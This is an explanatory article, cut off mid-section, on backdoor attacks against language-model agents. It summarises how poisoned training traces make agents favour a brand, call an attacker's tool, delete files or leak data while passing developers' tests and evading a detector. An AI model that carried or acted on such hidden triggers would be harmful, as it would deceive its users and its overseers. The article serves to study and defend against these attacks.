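# "Watch Out for Your Agents!": backdoor attacks on agents built on language models

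## What is a backdoor in an AI agent, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in an AI agent is behaviour that somebody has trained into the agent's model and appears only under a certain condition. Otherwise the agent does its job. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024), where LLM stands for large language model, Yang, Bi and colleagues asked what forms such a backdoor could take. Earlier research on backdoors in language models had mostly dealt with systems that answer questions. An agent also looks things up, calls tools and sometimes spends money, and trained-in misbehaviour can appear at any of those steps.

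### One shopping task, step by step

An agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools or a website and reading what comes back. Yang and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants black sneakers in size 10 for under $170. The agent first writes a *thought*, reasoning that it should search Amazon. It then takes an *action* by submitting a search with the shopper's requirements. The shop returns an *observation*, here a list of products with a Puma pair at $120 to $160 and an Adidas pair at $160 to $250. The agent picks the Puma because it fits the budget, selects the size and colour, and buys it. The full record of the task, from the request through every thought, action and observation, is a *trace*.

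Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced this way of mixing thoughts with actions, and Yang and colleagues assume it throughout. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and only adds text to what the model reads before its next step. Thoughts helped when Yao and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated online store that *WebShop* (2022) had introduced, with 1.18 million real product listings. Google's PaLM model bought a product that met every requirement in 40% of the test tasks when it used thoughts, compared with 30% when it used actions alone. Human experts reached about 60%. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) still presents the loop of thought, action and observation as a standard way to build an agent.

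Yang and colleagues write the loop in one line. Let $q$ be the user's request, $ta_i$ the thought and action of step $i$ taken together, and $o_i$ the observation that follows:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each thought and action it could produce next. $O$ is the environment, here the shop. The left half means that each step depends on the request and everything that has happened so far. The right half means that the environment produces the observation in response to the agent's latest action.

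The same model parameters produce every step the agent takes, so anyone who tampers with them can change any step. Each step also depends on the whole history, so the condition that triggers the change could be in the request or in anything the agent has read since.

### Why developers train on other people's traces

Yao and colleagues got most of their results without training a model. They put one to six example traces before the task for the model to imitate. However, complicated tasks need more examples than fit into the model's input, and smaller models learned the format badly from examples alone. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work, did much better in their first trials. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on 3,000 successful traces, it beat a version nearly eight times its size on a benchmark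 of questions that require several lookups, whichever prompting method they used on the larger one.

Someone has to produce the traces. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) observed that openly available models such as Meta's Llama 2 lagged far behind OpenAI's GPT-4 as agents. To narrow the gap, they had GPT-4 do most of the tasks in the ReAct format and kept the runs that went well. Of 1,485 shopping instructions, 351 yielded a trace worth keeping. They published 1,866 traces across six kinds of task as a dataset called AgentInstruct, along with Llama 2 models fine-tuned on it. For five of the six kinds, they kept only traces with a perfect final score. Because this filter checks the final result, it would also pass a trace that reached the right result through strange steps.

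Developers now routinely reuse such collections. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) converted 13 existing datasets into one format and released 1.3 million traces for others to train on. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web research, kept about 60,000 software-engineering traces from those it had collected. *SoFT* (2026) reused published traces, but its copy does not record which model wrote each one. Anyone checking that training set for tampering would start without knowing where each example came from.

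### Backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs, but otherwise worked about as well as one without the backdoor. The sticker is the *trigger*, which sets off the backdoor. The main method was *data poisoning*, which means planting the backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data.

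In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a topic. Yang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions about a politician called Allen fairly but gives hostile answers whenever a question mentions another politician called Bob. A user who never asks about Bob has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A jailbreak is one of two attacks that get confused with a backdoor. In a jailbreak, the attacker, usually the user, words a request so that the model provides something its safety training should have made it refuse. The distinction in *Patcher* (2026) is that a jailbreak leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas a backdoor is stored in them and persists from one conversation to the next.

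Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from a backdoor, at least in its indirect form, which matters most for agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this form as an attacker hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will later retrieve. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. Something the agent reads on a web page can also trigger some agent backdoors, so the two attacks can look identical from the outside. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) even treats "indirect prompt injection" as another name for backdoor attacks on agents.

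A backdoored agent can misbehave without reading any malicious instruction. Suppose an agent's backdoor makes it buy Adidas whenever Adidas shoes turn up in the search results. The product listing is an honest one for a real shoe, so a scanner looking for malicious commands would find nothing, and a clean model will shop normally in the same store. An injected instruction, by contrast, is on the page for any model to read, and a clean model may well obey it.

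The term "backdoor" has also broadened since. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) uses it for persistent triggers that an attacker places in an agent's planning, memory or tools, whether inside or outside the model. Yang and colleagues use it only for behaviour that training has put into the model's parameters.

### What the attacker controls, and what happens afterwards

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker's position a threat model. In this one the attacker either creates the traces or trains the agent, and the victim adopts the result. Neither route requires breaking into anything. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) calls it a common scenario that attackers upload compromised datasets and practitioners download them. (Later work moves the attacker further upstream, to the websites and tools where developers collect their traces.)

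An attacker who publishes a finished model, having controlled all of its training, has more power than one who publishes only traces. A victim who trains on published traces chooses the starting model, decides what other data to mix in, and runs the training. The poisoned traces may end up as a small fraction of the training data, and experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough to plant a backdoor.

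On either route, the backdoor has to get past the victim's checks. Gu and colleagues had already described this for image classifiers. In their setup, the user tests the delivered model on examples that the attacker never sees and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. The backdoor must therefore leave ordinary performance intact. The model then passes, because the test examples are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

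After the handover, the attacker has little control. Users write the requests, and the environment supplies the observations, which Yang and colleagues assume the attacker cannot directly alter. The attacker also cannot choose when the backdoor activates or stop it from activating. The attacker can only choose the trigger in advance, and a good one will appear in ordinary use, such as the word "sneakers" or a popular brand. Ordinary users can then set off the backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker need not be present, which Yang and colleagues count among the main differences from older backdoors. They distinguish forms of the attack by where the trigger appears and by whether the agent's final result changes or only the steps leading to it.

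### Two papers with a claim to be first

Wenkai Yang and Xiaohan Bi, who contributed equally, wrote *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* with four co-authors. The six worked at Renmin University of China, Peking University and WeChat AI, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They released the preprint in February 2024, presented a version at a workshop on language-model agents at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and then published the paper at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's largest conferences. The authors describe it as the first step in studying backdoors in agents and say that earlier and concurrent work covered only triggers in the user's request.

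Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) posted *BadAgent* as a preprint in June and published it in August at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Like Yang and colleagues, they thought they "could be the first" to study backdoors in agents, and they also put triggers in two places. In what they call an active attack, the trigger is in the agent's input text. In a passive attack, it is in the environment, for instance in a web page or a product listing. Yang and colleagues' February paper came about four months earlier. The two papers overlap enough that *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them one after the other.

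The attackers in the two papers differ slightly, though. In Wang and colleagues' active attack, the attacker gets access to an agent that somebody else has deployed and types in the trigger, for example to make a server-management agent download a malicious program. In their passive attack, the attacker has to get the trigger onto a site the agent will visit. Both attacks require the attacker to influence the agent's input after the handover, which Yang and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to do.

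Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a model, which victims then use directly or fine-tune further. They poisoned half of the fine-tuning data for three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and tested the models on operating-system commands, web navigation and shopping. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of test tasks containing the trigger in which the agent shows the planted behaviour. It was between 85% and 100% in every case. The planted behaviour never appeared on tasks without the trigger.

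Half is a large share of the training data to poison, but the amount hardly matters when the victim downloads a finished model and never sees that data. An attacker who can only contribute traces is much more constrained by the amount needed, and the evidence from *BadAgent* on this is mixed. At the lowest poisoning ratio in the study, 20%, the success rate on operating-system tasks was 35% with one fine-tuning method and 100% with another.

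More worryingly, the backdoors survived further training. Wang and colleagues tried an obvious defense, fine-tuning their backdoored models again on clean traces, and the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time in every case. On the shopping task, when the defender knew which layers of the network the attacker had altered, the average success rate went from 94.5% to 94.4%. For this second round they used a lightweight method that updates only a small set of added parameters. Heavier retraining might have worked better, but they did not try it, and they tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

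## What forms can an agent backdoor take?

An attacker who poisons traces, like an honest developer, wants fine-tuning to make the steps in the training traces more likely, but the attacker has altered some of those traces. Yang and colleagues therefore write the attack as an ordinary training objective and get the different forms of backdoor by varying which parts of a trace the attacker changes.

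### The attacker's objective

As before, $\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i})$ is the probability of a single step, given the request and everything that has happened so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the chance that the agent goes through a whole trace, provided the environment returns the same observations. The attacker wants that product to be large for poisoned traces:

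$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\, ta_i^*) \sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(ta_i^* \mid q^*, ta_{<i}^*, o_{<i}^*)\right]$$

$D^*$ is the set of poisoned traces, and an asterisk marks anything that belongs to one of them. $N$ is the number of steps, so $ta_N^*$ contains the final answer. The symbol $\prod$ multiplies the step probabilities, $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over the poisoned traces, and $\max_\theta$ means training adjusts the parameters to make this average as large as possible.

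A poisoned trace might have three steps, in which the agent searches for Adidas sneakers, opens the first pair and buys it. A clean model might give these steps probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9 (all numbers here are made up). Their product is 0.009, so the agent would almost never take all three steps. After training on poisoned traces, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, which multiply to about 0.84. Most of the increase comes from the search. Once the shop has returned a page of Adidas shoes, even a clean model may well buy a pair, so the attacker mainly has to corrupt the choice of search.

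The observations appear only to the right of the bar, as input to the model. Yang and colleagues do not train the model to produce them, because the environment supplies them and the attacker cannot modify them directly. The attack can still change them indirectly, since a search for Adidas returns different products from a search for sneakers in general.

To keep the backdoor hidden, which the formula does not ensure, the attacker relies on clean traces in the same training data. The model learns from these traces to work normally when the trigger is absent.

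### When the final result changes

The forms of the attack differ in whether the agent's final result changes and where the trigger is. In a *Query-Attack*, the trigger is in the user's request and the final result changes. In Yang and colleagues' running example, the trigger is the word "sneakers". The backdoored agent writes in its first thought that it should look for Adidas, and then searches only for Adidas. The shop returns two Adidas pairs, priced at $130 to $200 and $150 to $230, and the agent buys the cheaper one. The search results don't include the Puma pair that a clean agent would have bought.

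In an *Observation-Attack*, the trigger is in something the environment returns, and the attack again changes the final result. Here the agent searches normally and gets a list with a Puma pair at $120 to $160 and an Adidas pair at $140 to $200. The Adidas listing is the trigger, so the agent buys that pair without considering whether the Puma is a better deal. If the shop had listed no Adidas shoes, the agent would have behaved like a clean one.

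The formulas for these two attacks include a number $j$, which counts the normal steps before the backdoor takes effect. With a hat over everything the attacker has changed, the steps of a poisoned trace look like this:

$$ta_1, \ldots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \ldots, \hat{ta}_N$$

In the Query-Attack on the sneaker shopper, $j$ is 0 because the first thought is already about Adidas. In other Query-Attacks, $j$ can be larger. Yang and colleagues describe an agent asked to delete one file. It looks through the directories as usual, and only then decides to delete every file in the directory. Someone who checked only the first few steps would find nothing wrong. In an Observation-Attack, $j$ is never 0, because the agent has to act before the environment returns anything.

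### When only the steps change

In a *Thought-Attack*, the backdoor changes the agent's intermediate steps but leaves the final result correct. Given a translation task, the backdoored agent always calls the tool the attacker picked, Google Translator in the paper's example, instead of choosing among several, and still translates the text correctly. If the attacker runs the tool, a single call lets them read the user's text. In the shopping version, the agent searches eBay instead of Amazon and buys the same Puma pair as a clean agent.

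The formula for this attack shows every step except the last with a hat, which marks a step as changed by the attacker. This is a simplification. Yang and colleagues note that in practice the attacker may change only some of the steps.

Whether this is an attack depends on who chose the tool. A company could have good reasons to train its agent to use only the translator it has approved, and the paper suggests using the technique to build personalised agents. The harm comes from sending the user's text somewhere the user does not know about and would not have agreed to.

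Backdoors in chat models look like a special case of all this. If a model answers in a single step, $N$ is 1 and there is no history, so the trigger can only be in the request and the planted behaviour can only be in the answer. What remains is a Query-Attack with $j$ equal to 0. (A chat model that reasons before it answers has intermediate text to corrupt as well, but without tools its reasoning cannot send anyone's data anywhere.)

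### Four combinations and three names

The trigger can be in the user's request or in an observation, and the final result can be correct or not. That gives four combinations, but Yang and colleagues name only three forms. Although their formula for Thought-Attack marks no trigger, the agent in their experiment is supposed to favour one tool whenever the user wants a translation, so the topic of the request serves as the trigger. The combination they don't name is a trigger in an observation with a correct final result. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) later built such a backdoor in *Malice in Agentland*, with agents that leaked user data when they read the trigger and still completed the task.

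| | Trigger in the request | Trigger in an observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Final result changes** | Query-Attack: searches only for Adidas | Observation-Attack: picks Adidas if it is listed |
| **Final result stays correct** | Thought-Attack, as tested: always calls one translation tool | No name in the 2024 paper: leaks data and completes the task |

"Thought-Attack" is also a poor name, because the attack changes actions as well as thoughts, and the actions cause the harm. A Query-Attack changes thoughts too. The name has already misled readers. Boisvert and colleagues summarise the 2024 taxonomy as covering "observation and thought-level triggers", although the trigger in a Thought-Attack is not in a thought.

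It is not always clear whether an attack changes the final result. In the formula, $ta_N$ is the agent's last thought and answer. Suppose the file-deleting agent empties the directory and then reports, truthfully, that the unwanted file is gone. A clean agent would give the same answer, so under the formula this is a Thought-Attack, yet the paper presents it as a Query-Attack. It makes more sense to count the state of the disk as part of the result, but then the fact that a stranger now has the user's text should arguably count too. The distinction between the two attacks is probably best treated as a rough guide to whether a user who checks only what they asked for would find the damage.

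### Do everyday triggers help the attacker?

Yang and colleagues argue that backdoors in agents could do more harm to society than those in chat models. They say that only the attacker knows the trigger of a traditional backdoor, so the attacker usually sets it off, and the main victim is whoever deployed the model. An agent's trigger can be a phrase as common as "buy sneakers", so any customer can set off the backdoor, and the attacker profits.

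This argument is about triggers, and chat models can have everyday triggers too. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose trigger is the politician Bob, ordinary users also set off the backdoor. Backdoored agents can do more harm, though, because they can spend the user's money or delete the user's files.

Three years earlier, the same first author had treated accidental activation as a weakness. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews, triggered by a long sentence about a trip to the cinema. The full sentence activated it 96% of the time, but two shorter versions, of a kind that people often write in reviews, activated it 94% and 93% of the time. Honest reviewers would therefore keep setting off the backdoor, and the public would eventually find out. *BadNL* (2020) describes a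 similar trade-off for single words. Common trigger words are hard to detect, but they also appear in clean inputs, which generally makes the attack less effective.

An attacker who puts a backdoor in a shopping agent wants users to trigger it by accident, but an everyday trigger may well turn up in the developer's own tests too, which risks exposing the backdoor. If 1% of requests mention sneakers, a developer who tries 200 random requests has an 87% chance of including at least one that does. If the trigger appears in one request in 100,000, the chance is 0.2%.

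Still, a developer can set off the trigger without noticing the backdoor. One Adidas purchase within the budget looks normal, and the developer would have to see many sneaker purchases, or compare the agent with a clean one, to spot the pattern. An agent that empties a directory would stand out the first time. Everyday triggers therefore probably suit only misbehaviour that could pass for a reasonable decision, such as favouring a brand or a tool.

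The sneaker backdoor also rarely affected other requests. Yang and colleagues gave each backdoored agent 200 requests that did not mention sneakers, and it bought Adidas only once or twice, always when the user wanted "shoes". They suspect that the model represents "sneakers" and "shoes" similarly.

### A chain of triggers

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, with a backdoor that is very hard to set off by accident. It needs several triggers in a fixed order. A rare string in the request makes the agent take a first malicious action, which leads to a page containing the next trigger, and so on. If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent abandons the attack and returns to the user's task. The attack begins like a Query-Attack but needs the right observations to continue.

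In a three-step version on the simulated store WebShop, the attacker aimed to make the agent buy the most expensive item. The attack succeeded almost every time on four text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and incomplete chains almost never triggered it. The backdoored agents also handled distracting pages better than the baseline models, and some improved on ordinary tasks. A developer who chose between models on performance alone could therefore prefer the backdoored one.

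But customers won't type the rare string by chance, so this attacker can't rely on them to trigger the backdoor unknowingly and has to get the string into the request some other way. The design also assumes full control over the training data and process, which someone who only contributes traces doesn't have.

### Backdoors outside the model

All of these attacks change the model's parameters. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead alters the agent's memory. Many agents store past requests with their solutions, look up the most similar ones when a new request comes in, and use them as examples. The lookup relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts as points in a space where similar texts are close together. The attacker adds a few malicious examples to the memory and uses optimisation to find a trigger that moves any request containing it into a separate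 region of that space, near the planted examples. Without the trigger, the agent retrieves its usual memories and works normally.

Chen and colleagues tested this on agents for driving, question answering and health records, with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. Their abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but their introduction reports that the agents retrieved the planted examples 82% of the time and that the attack worked from start to finish only 63% of the time. The planted examples would remain after retraining the model, so they would have to be cleaned out of the memory. To a user, the attack would look just like a Query-Attack, but it is not a backdoor by the 2024 definition.

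*BackdoorAgent* includes such attacks by classifying them by the part of the agent that the attacker interferes with: planning, memory or tool use. Each part adds text that the agent reads at later steps, so tampering with one can affect the others. For GPT models, the abstract reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58% when the attacker targets planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools. These are average attack success rates, as the results section labels them, rather than measures of how often a trigger survives from one step to the next. They exactly match the averages for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on the coding, question-answering and driving tasks.

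Even as success rates, these averages are a weak basis for ranking the three parts. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, which works through the prompt rather than a trained-in backdoor. The tool figure averages two attacks, one that succeeded 79% to 96% of the time and another that succeeded 4% to 83% of the time. The memory figure applies when the attacker has poisoned 20% of the memory. At 10%, it falls to 53%, below the tool figure. The averages also leave out a web-browsing task on which every attack against GPT-4o-mini succeeded less than 9% of the time.

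The Observation-Attack is also hard to sort by component, because the attacker tampers with the model but the trigger arrives through a tool. Other attacks move between components over time. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), malicious text in a tool's result becomes part of the session's record, goes into the agent's memory and comes back in later sessions. *Agents of Chaos*, a review by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) that distinguishes 284 attacks across 98 sources, handles such cases by separately recording where the attacker inserts something and what condition later activates it. In the sneaker shopper's Observation-Attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the backdoor is activated by an Adidas listing, which may appear months later in a shop the attacker has never touched.

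## What did the paper's experiments show?

Yang and colleagues used 50 poisoned traces, less than 3% of the training data, to make a small shopping agent favour Adidas on all 100 sneaker requests they tried. Wang and colleagues, by comparison, poisoned half of their training data. A backdoor that reacts to the search results was harder to plant, and worked on 78 of 100 requests with the same number of poisoned traces.

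### How the shopping tests worked

Yang and colleagues tested the Query-Attack and the Observation-Attack in the simulated store WebShop. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 traces from Zeng and colleagues. Of these, 351 cover shopping, and the rest cover household tasks in a text game, web navigation, databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs.

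The researchers added up to 50 poisoned traces to this collection, all about buying sneakers. GPT-4 produced these traces, as it had most of the honest ones. The researchers kept only poisoned traces in which the agent favoured Adidas and still did reasonably well at the shopping task, so a developer who filtered out low-scoring traces might well have let them through.

There are two ways to say how much of the data is poisoned, and they give quite different impressions:

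$$\frac{50}{1866+50} \approx 2.6\% \qquad\qquad \frac{50}{351+50} \approx 12.5\%$$

The left-hand figure is the share of all training traces, and the right-hand figure is the share of shopping traces.

Adding 50 traces about sneakers could change a model even if the traces were honest, so Yang and colleagues trained a control model on the original data plus 50 honest traces for the same requests. They tested every model on 100 sneaker requests, 200 other shopping requests and the five other kinds of task.

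"Watch Out for Your Agents!" tested each form of attack on a single target task, and only with agents that follow the ReAct pattern. The researchers acknowledge these limits, but they expect other agents to be vulnerable too because those agents reason in similar ways.

### How many poisoned traces it took

| Poisoned traces | Share of all data | Share of shopping data | Query-Attack success | Observation-Attack success |
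|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 0, plus 50 honest ones (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

With only five poisoned traces, the Query-Attack succeeded 37% of the time. That rate would be poor for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work on one particular occasion, but good enough for one who profits from every sneaker sale it diverts.

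Even without a backdoor, an agent sometimes buys Adidas because it is the best choice. The Observation-Attack test can't distinguish these purchases from the planted behaviour, which is why the clean models have rates of 7% to 9% in the last column.

With 100 test requests, the success rates are approximate. For 78%, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

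or about 8 percentage points either way. The gap between 78% and 100% is much too large to be chance in the choice of requests. So is the jump in the Observation-Attack from 50% to 78% when the number of poisoned traces rose from 30 to 40. But the margin leaves out a different source of variation, which is that fine-tuning the same model twice can give somewhat different results. The paper gives one figure per setting, so it's hard to know whether something really changes between 30 and 40 traces or whether one training run went unusually well.

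Yang and colleagues think the gap between the two attacks arises because an agent learns to notice and respond to a trigger in the user's request more easily than one hidden in an observation. This is plausible, since a page of search results contains a lot of other text. But the planted behaviours also differ. In the Query-Attack, the agent adds the same word to its first search every time, while in the Observation-Attack it has to pick out the right listing from a page that is different every time. A cleaner comparison would have kept the behaviour the same and moved only the trigger.

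The trigger in the Observation-Attack is also unclear. All the poisoned traces were about sneakers, and so were all the test requests that contained the trigger. The agent may have learned to prefer Adidas whenever Adidas is listed, or only when it is listed and the user wants sneakers. In the second case, part of the trigger is in the request after all. Tests with Adidas shirts or bags would have helped to settle this. The paper did check for accidental activations, and found occasional Adidas purchases for users who wanted "shoes", but it checked only the Query-Attack models.

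### What the customer lost

WebShop scores each purchase by how well it matches the request, here on a scale up to 100. On sneaker requests, the clean model averaged 65.4, the control model 61.8, and the Query-Attack model with 50 poisoned traces 48.3. On the requests for the Observation-Attack, the corresponding scores were 64.5, 54.8, and 40.0.

Measured against the control model, which is the fairer comparison, the Observation-Attack lowered the score by about 15 points rather than 24. Training on fifty clean traces had already lowered it by almost 10 points, which suggests that differences of a few points between these models mean very little.

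Even the 15 points may overstate the loss for a typical customer. For the Observation-Attack, Yang and colleagues chose test requests where a normal search returns Adidas sneakers but clean models would not select them. (The selection was evidently imperfect, given the 7% to 9% in the table.) In many of those cases the clean agent probably had a good reason to prefer another brand. Customers for whom the Adidas pair was the best choice anyway would lose nothing, but the test mostly leaves them out.

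"Watch Out for Your Agents!" gives two reasons for the lower scores. If none of the Adidas shoes fit the request, the agent may click back and forth until it runs out of steps. When it does buy something, it has chosen from a smaller range. The second reason seems to matter more, at least with 50 poisoned traces. The Query-Attack model completed 94% of the sneaker requests, compared with 86% for the clean model and 84% for the control, so it can't have got stuck more often. The shoes it bought matched the requests less well.

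Making an agent prefer Adidas is a mild harm, and it probably doesn't conflict with anything Llama 2 learned in safety training. These results therefore don't show whether 50 traces would be enough to make an agent delete everything in a directory. Wang and colleagues planted more destructive behaviour, but they used far more poisoned data.

### Would a developer have noticed?

On the 200 ordinary shopping requests, the Query-Attack model with 50 poisoned traces scored 60.8, close to the control model's 61.7. The Observation-Attack model scored 65.1, slightly above its control. The Observation-Attack did not consistently lower performance on the other five tasks. The Query-Attack model did somewhat worse than its control on four of them, including databases, where its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 28% for the control.

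Yang and colleagues think the Query-Attack interferes more than the Observation-Attack because it changes the agent's first thought, which may affect how the agent begins other tasks. After an Observation-Attack, the agent still starts normally. The results fit this explanation, but the differences are small and each model was trained only once.

The nearly unchanged scores on some of these tasks are also weak evidence that a backdoor in a capable agent would stay hidden, because the clean model did badly on them. It got 4.5% of the steps right in web navigation and completed 11% of the operating-system tasks, so a backdoor could not have lowered the scores much. The scores for shopping and household tasks, where the clean model did much better, are stronger evidence.

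### Wider triggers and more training data

In a variant of both attacks, the trigger was any of several words for things that Adidas sells, such as shirts, boots and clothing. With 50 poisoned traces, the Query-Attack then succeeded 68% of the time and the Observation-Attack 61%, down from 100% and 78%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the honest traces. AgentInstruct already contains traces in which the agent is asked for shirts or boots and buys another brand, and these teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. This limits the use of everyday triggers, regardless of the developer's tests. Honest data will contradict the poisoned traces more often when the trigger is more common, so the attacker will probably need more poisoned traces.

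Clean data on unrelated subjects did much less to protect the model. Another variant added about 3,800 general chat conversations to the training data, as a developer might do to keep an agent good at ordinary conversation. The 50 poisoned traces made up 0.9% of that data, yet the Query-Attack still succeeded 99% of the time. In the main experiment, 20 poisoned traces made up a slightly larger share, 1.1%, but the attack succeeded only 73% of the time. The poisoned share of all training data is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack will work.

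The attack's success may depend instead on the number of poisoned traces or on their share of the shopping data. The experiments can't separate these two possibilities, because they always used 351 honest shopping traces. The difference is important for anyone who combines many datasets, because adding more honest shopping traces could be an easy defence if the share matters but won't help much if the number does.

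"Watch Out for Your Agents!" concludes that the extra chat data "barely affect the attacking effectiveness". That is true of the Query-Attack, but the Observation-Attack's success rate fell from 78% to 64%, barely more than chance would explain with 100 test requests.

The chat variant has a stranger result, which "Watch Out for Your Agents!" doesn't discuss. On ordinary shopping requests, the clean model scored 53.4 and the two backdoored models scored 44.3 and 43.6. On sneaker requests, all three scored between 46 and 49. The backdoored agents therefore did about as well as the clean agent on sneaker requests but 9 to 10 points worse on ordinary ones, which is the reverse of what an attacker wants. This variant had no control model with 50 honest traces, so the poisoning may not be the cause. Still, a developer with a clean model for comparison would have had a reason to investigate.

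### Steering an agent to one translation tool

For the Thought-Attack, Yang and colleagues switched to ToolBench, a collection of about 126,000 traces in which a model calls online tools. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on roughly 4,000 of these traces, along with 80 traces of translation tasks. Three tools could translate, and the attacker wanted the agent to use a particular one. The researchers varied the share of the 80 traces that called this tool from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and split the remaining traces equally between the other two tools.

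"Watch Out for Your Agents!" measures the attack's success in two ways. The strict measure counts a test task as a success only if the agent calls the attacker's tool and no other translation tool, while the looser one requires at least one call to the attacker's tool. If the attacker wants to read the user's text, the looser measure is the relevant one, because a single call is enough. The strict measure matters more when the attacker earns money from each translation and so wants all the calls.

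By both measures, the poisoned agents were more likely than the clean one to use the chosen tool on 100 translation requests. They completed their tasks about as well as the clean agent did.

The choice of clean model makes the effect look larger than it would in practice, though. That model had trained on 40 traces for each of the two rival tools and none for the attacker's, which made it less likely to choose the attacker's tool. A neutral dataset would have had about 27 traces for each of the three tools.

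All the translation traces in this experiment came from ToolBench, so nobody had to write a malicious one. The poisoning consisted entirely of choosing which traces to include. An honest developer whose examples happened to use a single translator would end up with the same agent. This makes the result less surprising, since models generally do what their examples do, but more worrying for security, because someone could read all 80 traces, find every one correct and harmless, and still train the agent the attacker wanted.

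### A defence that looks for unusual thoughts

Yang and colleagues also tried to detect the two shopping attacks with DAN, a method four of the six authors had helped develop for text classifiers in 2022. DAN examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, because a triggered backdoor may make them unusual even when the text looks normal.

To decide what counts as unusual, the defender records activations on clean examples and then measures how far a new case lies from them, using the Mahalanobis distance:

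$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for the new case, $\mu$ is the average list for clean examples, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations normally vary, separately and together. The measure is useful because it divides by this normal variation. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 and another, independent of it, by 1. Being 5 above average is unremarkable for the first but very odd for the second, so the formula gives the second difference ten times the weight.

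An agent writes many thoughts, and the backdoor could affect any of them, so the defender doesn't know where to look, as they would with a classifier's single answer. "Watch Out for Your Agents!" therefore tested DAN in two situations. In the realistic one, the defender checks every thought. In the other, which the paper calls impractical, the defender is told in which round the trigger appeared and checks only the next thought. Each situation was tested with the activations at the last token of a thought (a token is a word or piece of a word) and with the average over all its tokens.

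With the alarm threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean cases, DAN missed 95% to 96% of the Query-Attack cases when the defender had to check every thought. This is no better than chance, because an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would also miss 95%. When the defender knew the round, DAN still missed 83% to 91%. It missed every Observation-Attack case in both situations.

The activations did contain some information about the attack. Given a random backdoored case and a random clean case, DAN scored the backdoored one higher 74% to 82% of the time for the Query-Attack and 62% to 69% of the time for the Observation-Attack, where guessing would give 50%. But the backdoored cases were only moderately unusual, and most scored below a threshold that 5% of clean cases exceeded. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also cause many more false alarms.

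Yang and colleagues suspect that the planted behaviour is too small a part of what the agent writes for DAN to detect easily. One mention of Adidas in a long thought may hardly change the overall activations. Their broader claim, that existing defences for text models don't easily stop agent backdoors, is based only on DAN, which was designed for a different task. They didn't test DAN against the Thought-Attack, though they expect it to be even harder to detect.

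For now, "Watch Out for Your Agents!" advised developers to check the quality and toxicity of traces before training on them. A careful reader of the sneaker traces might notice that every customer ends up with the same brand. Each translation trace would pass such a check on its own, so a developer would have to count how often each tool is used across the traces to find the problem.

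## Do newer agents have the same weakness, and can the backdoors be found or removed?

The 2024 experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which was a weak agent even then. Researchers have since planted more harmful backdoors in newer and larger models. *Malice in Agentland* reports the broadest set of tests. Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, released it in October 2025 and presented it at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026. Its agents, mentioned earlier, leak user data to an outside server and still complete their tasks.

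### Three routes to the same backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues compare three ways an attacker can get a backdoor into an agent. Two of them also appear in the 2024 studies, where the attacker supplies poisoned traces or publishes a model that already contains the backdoor.

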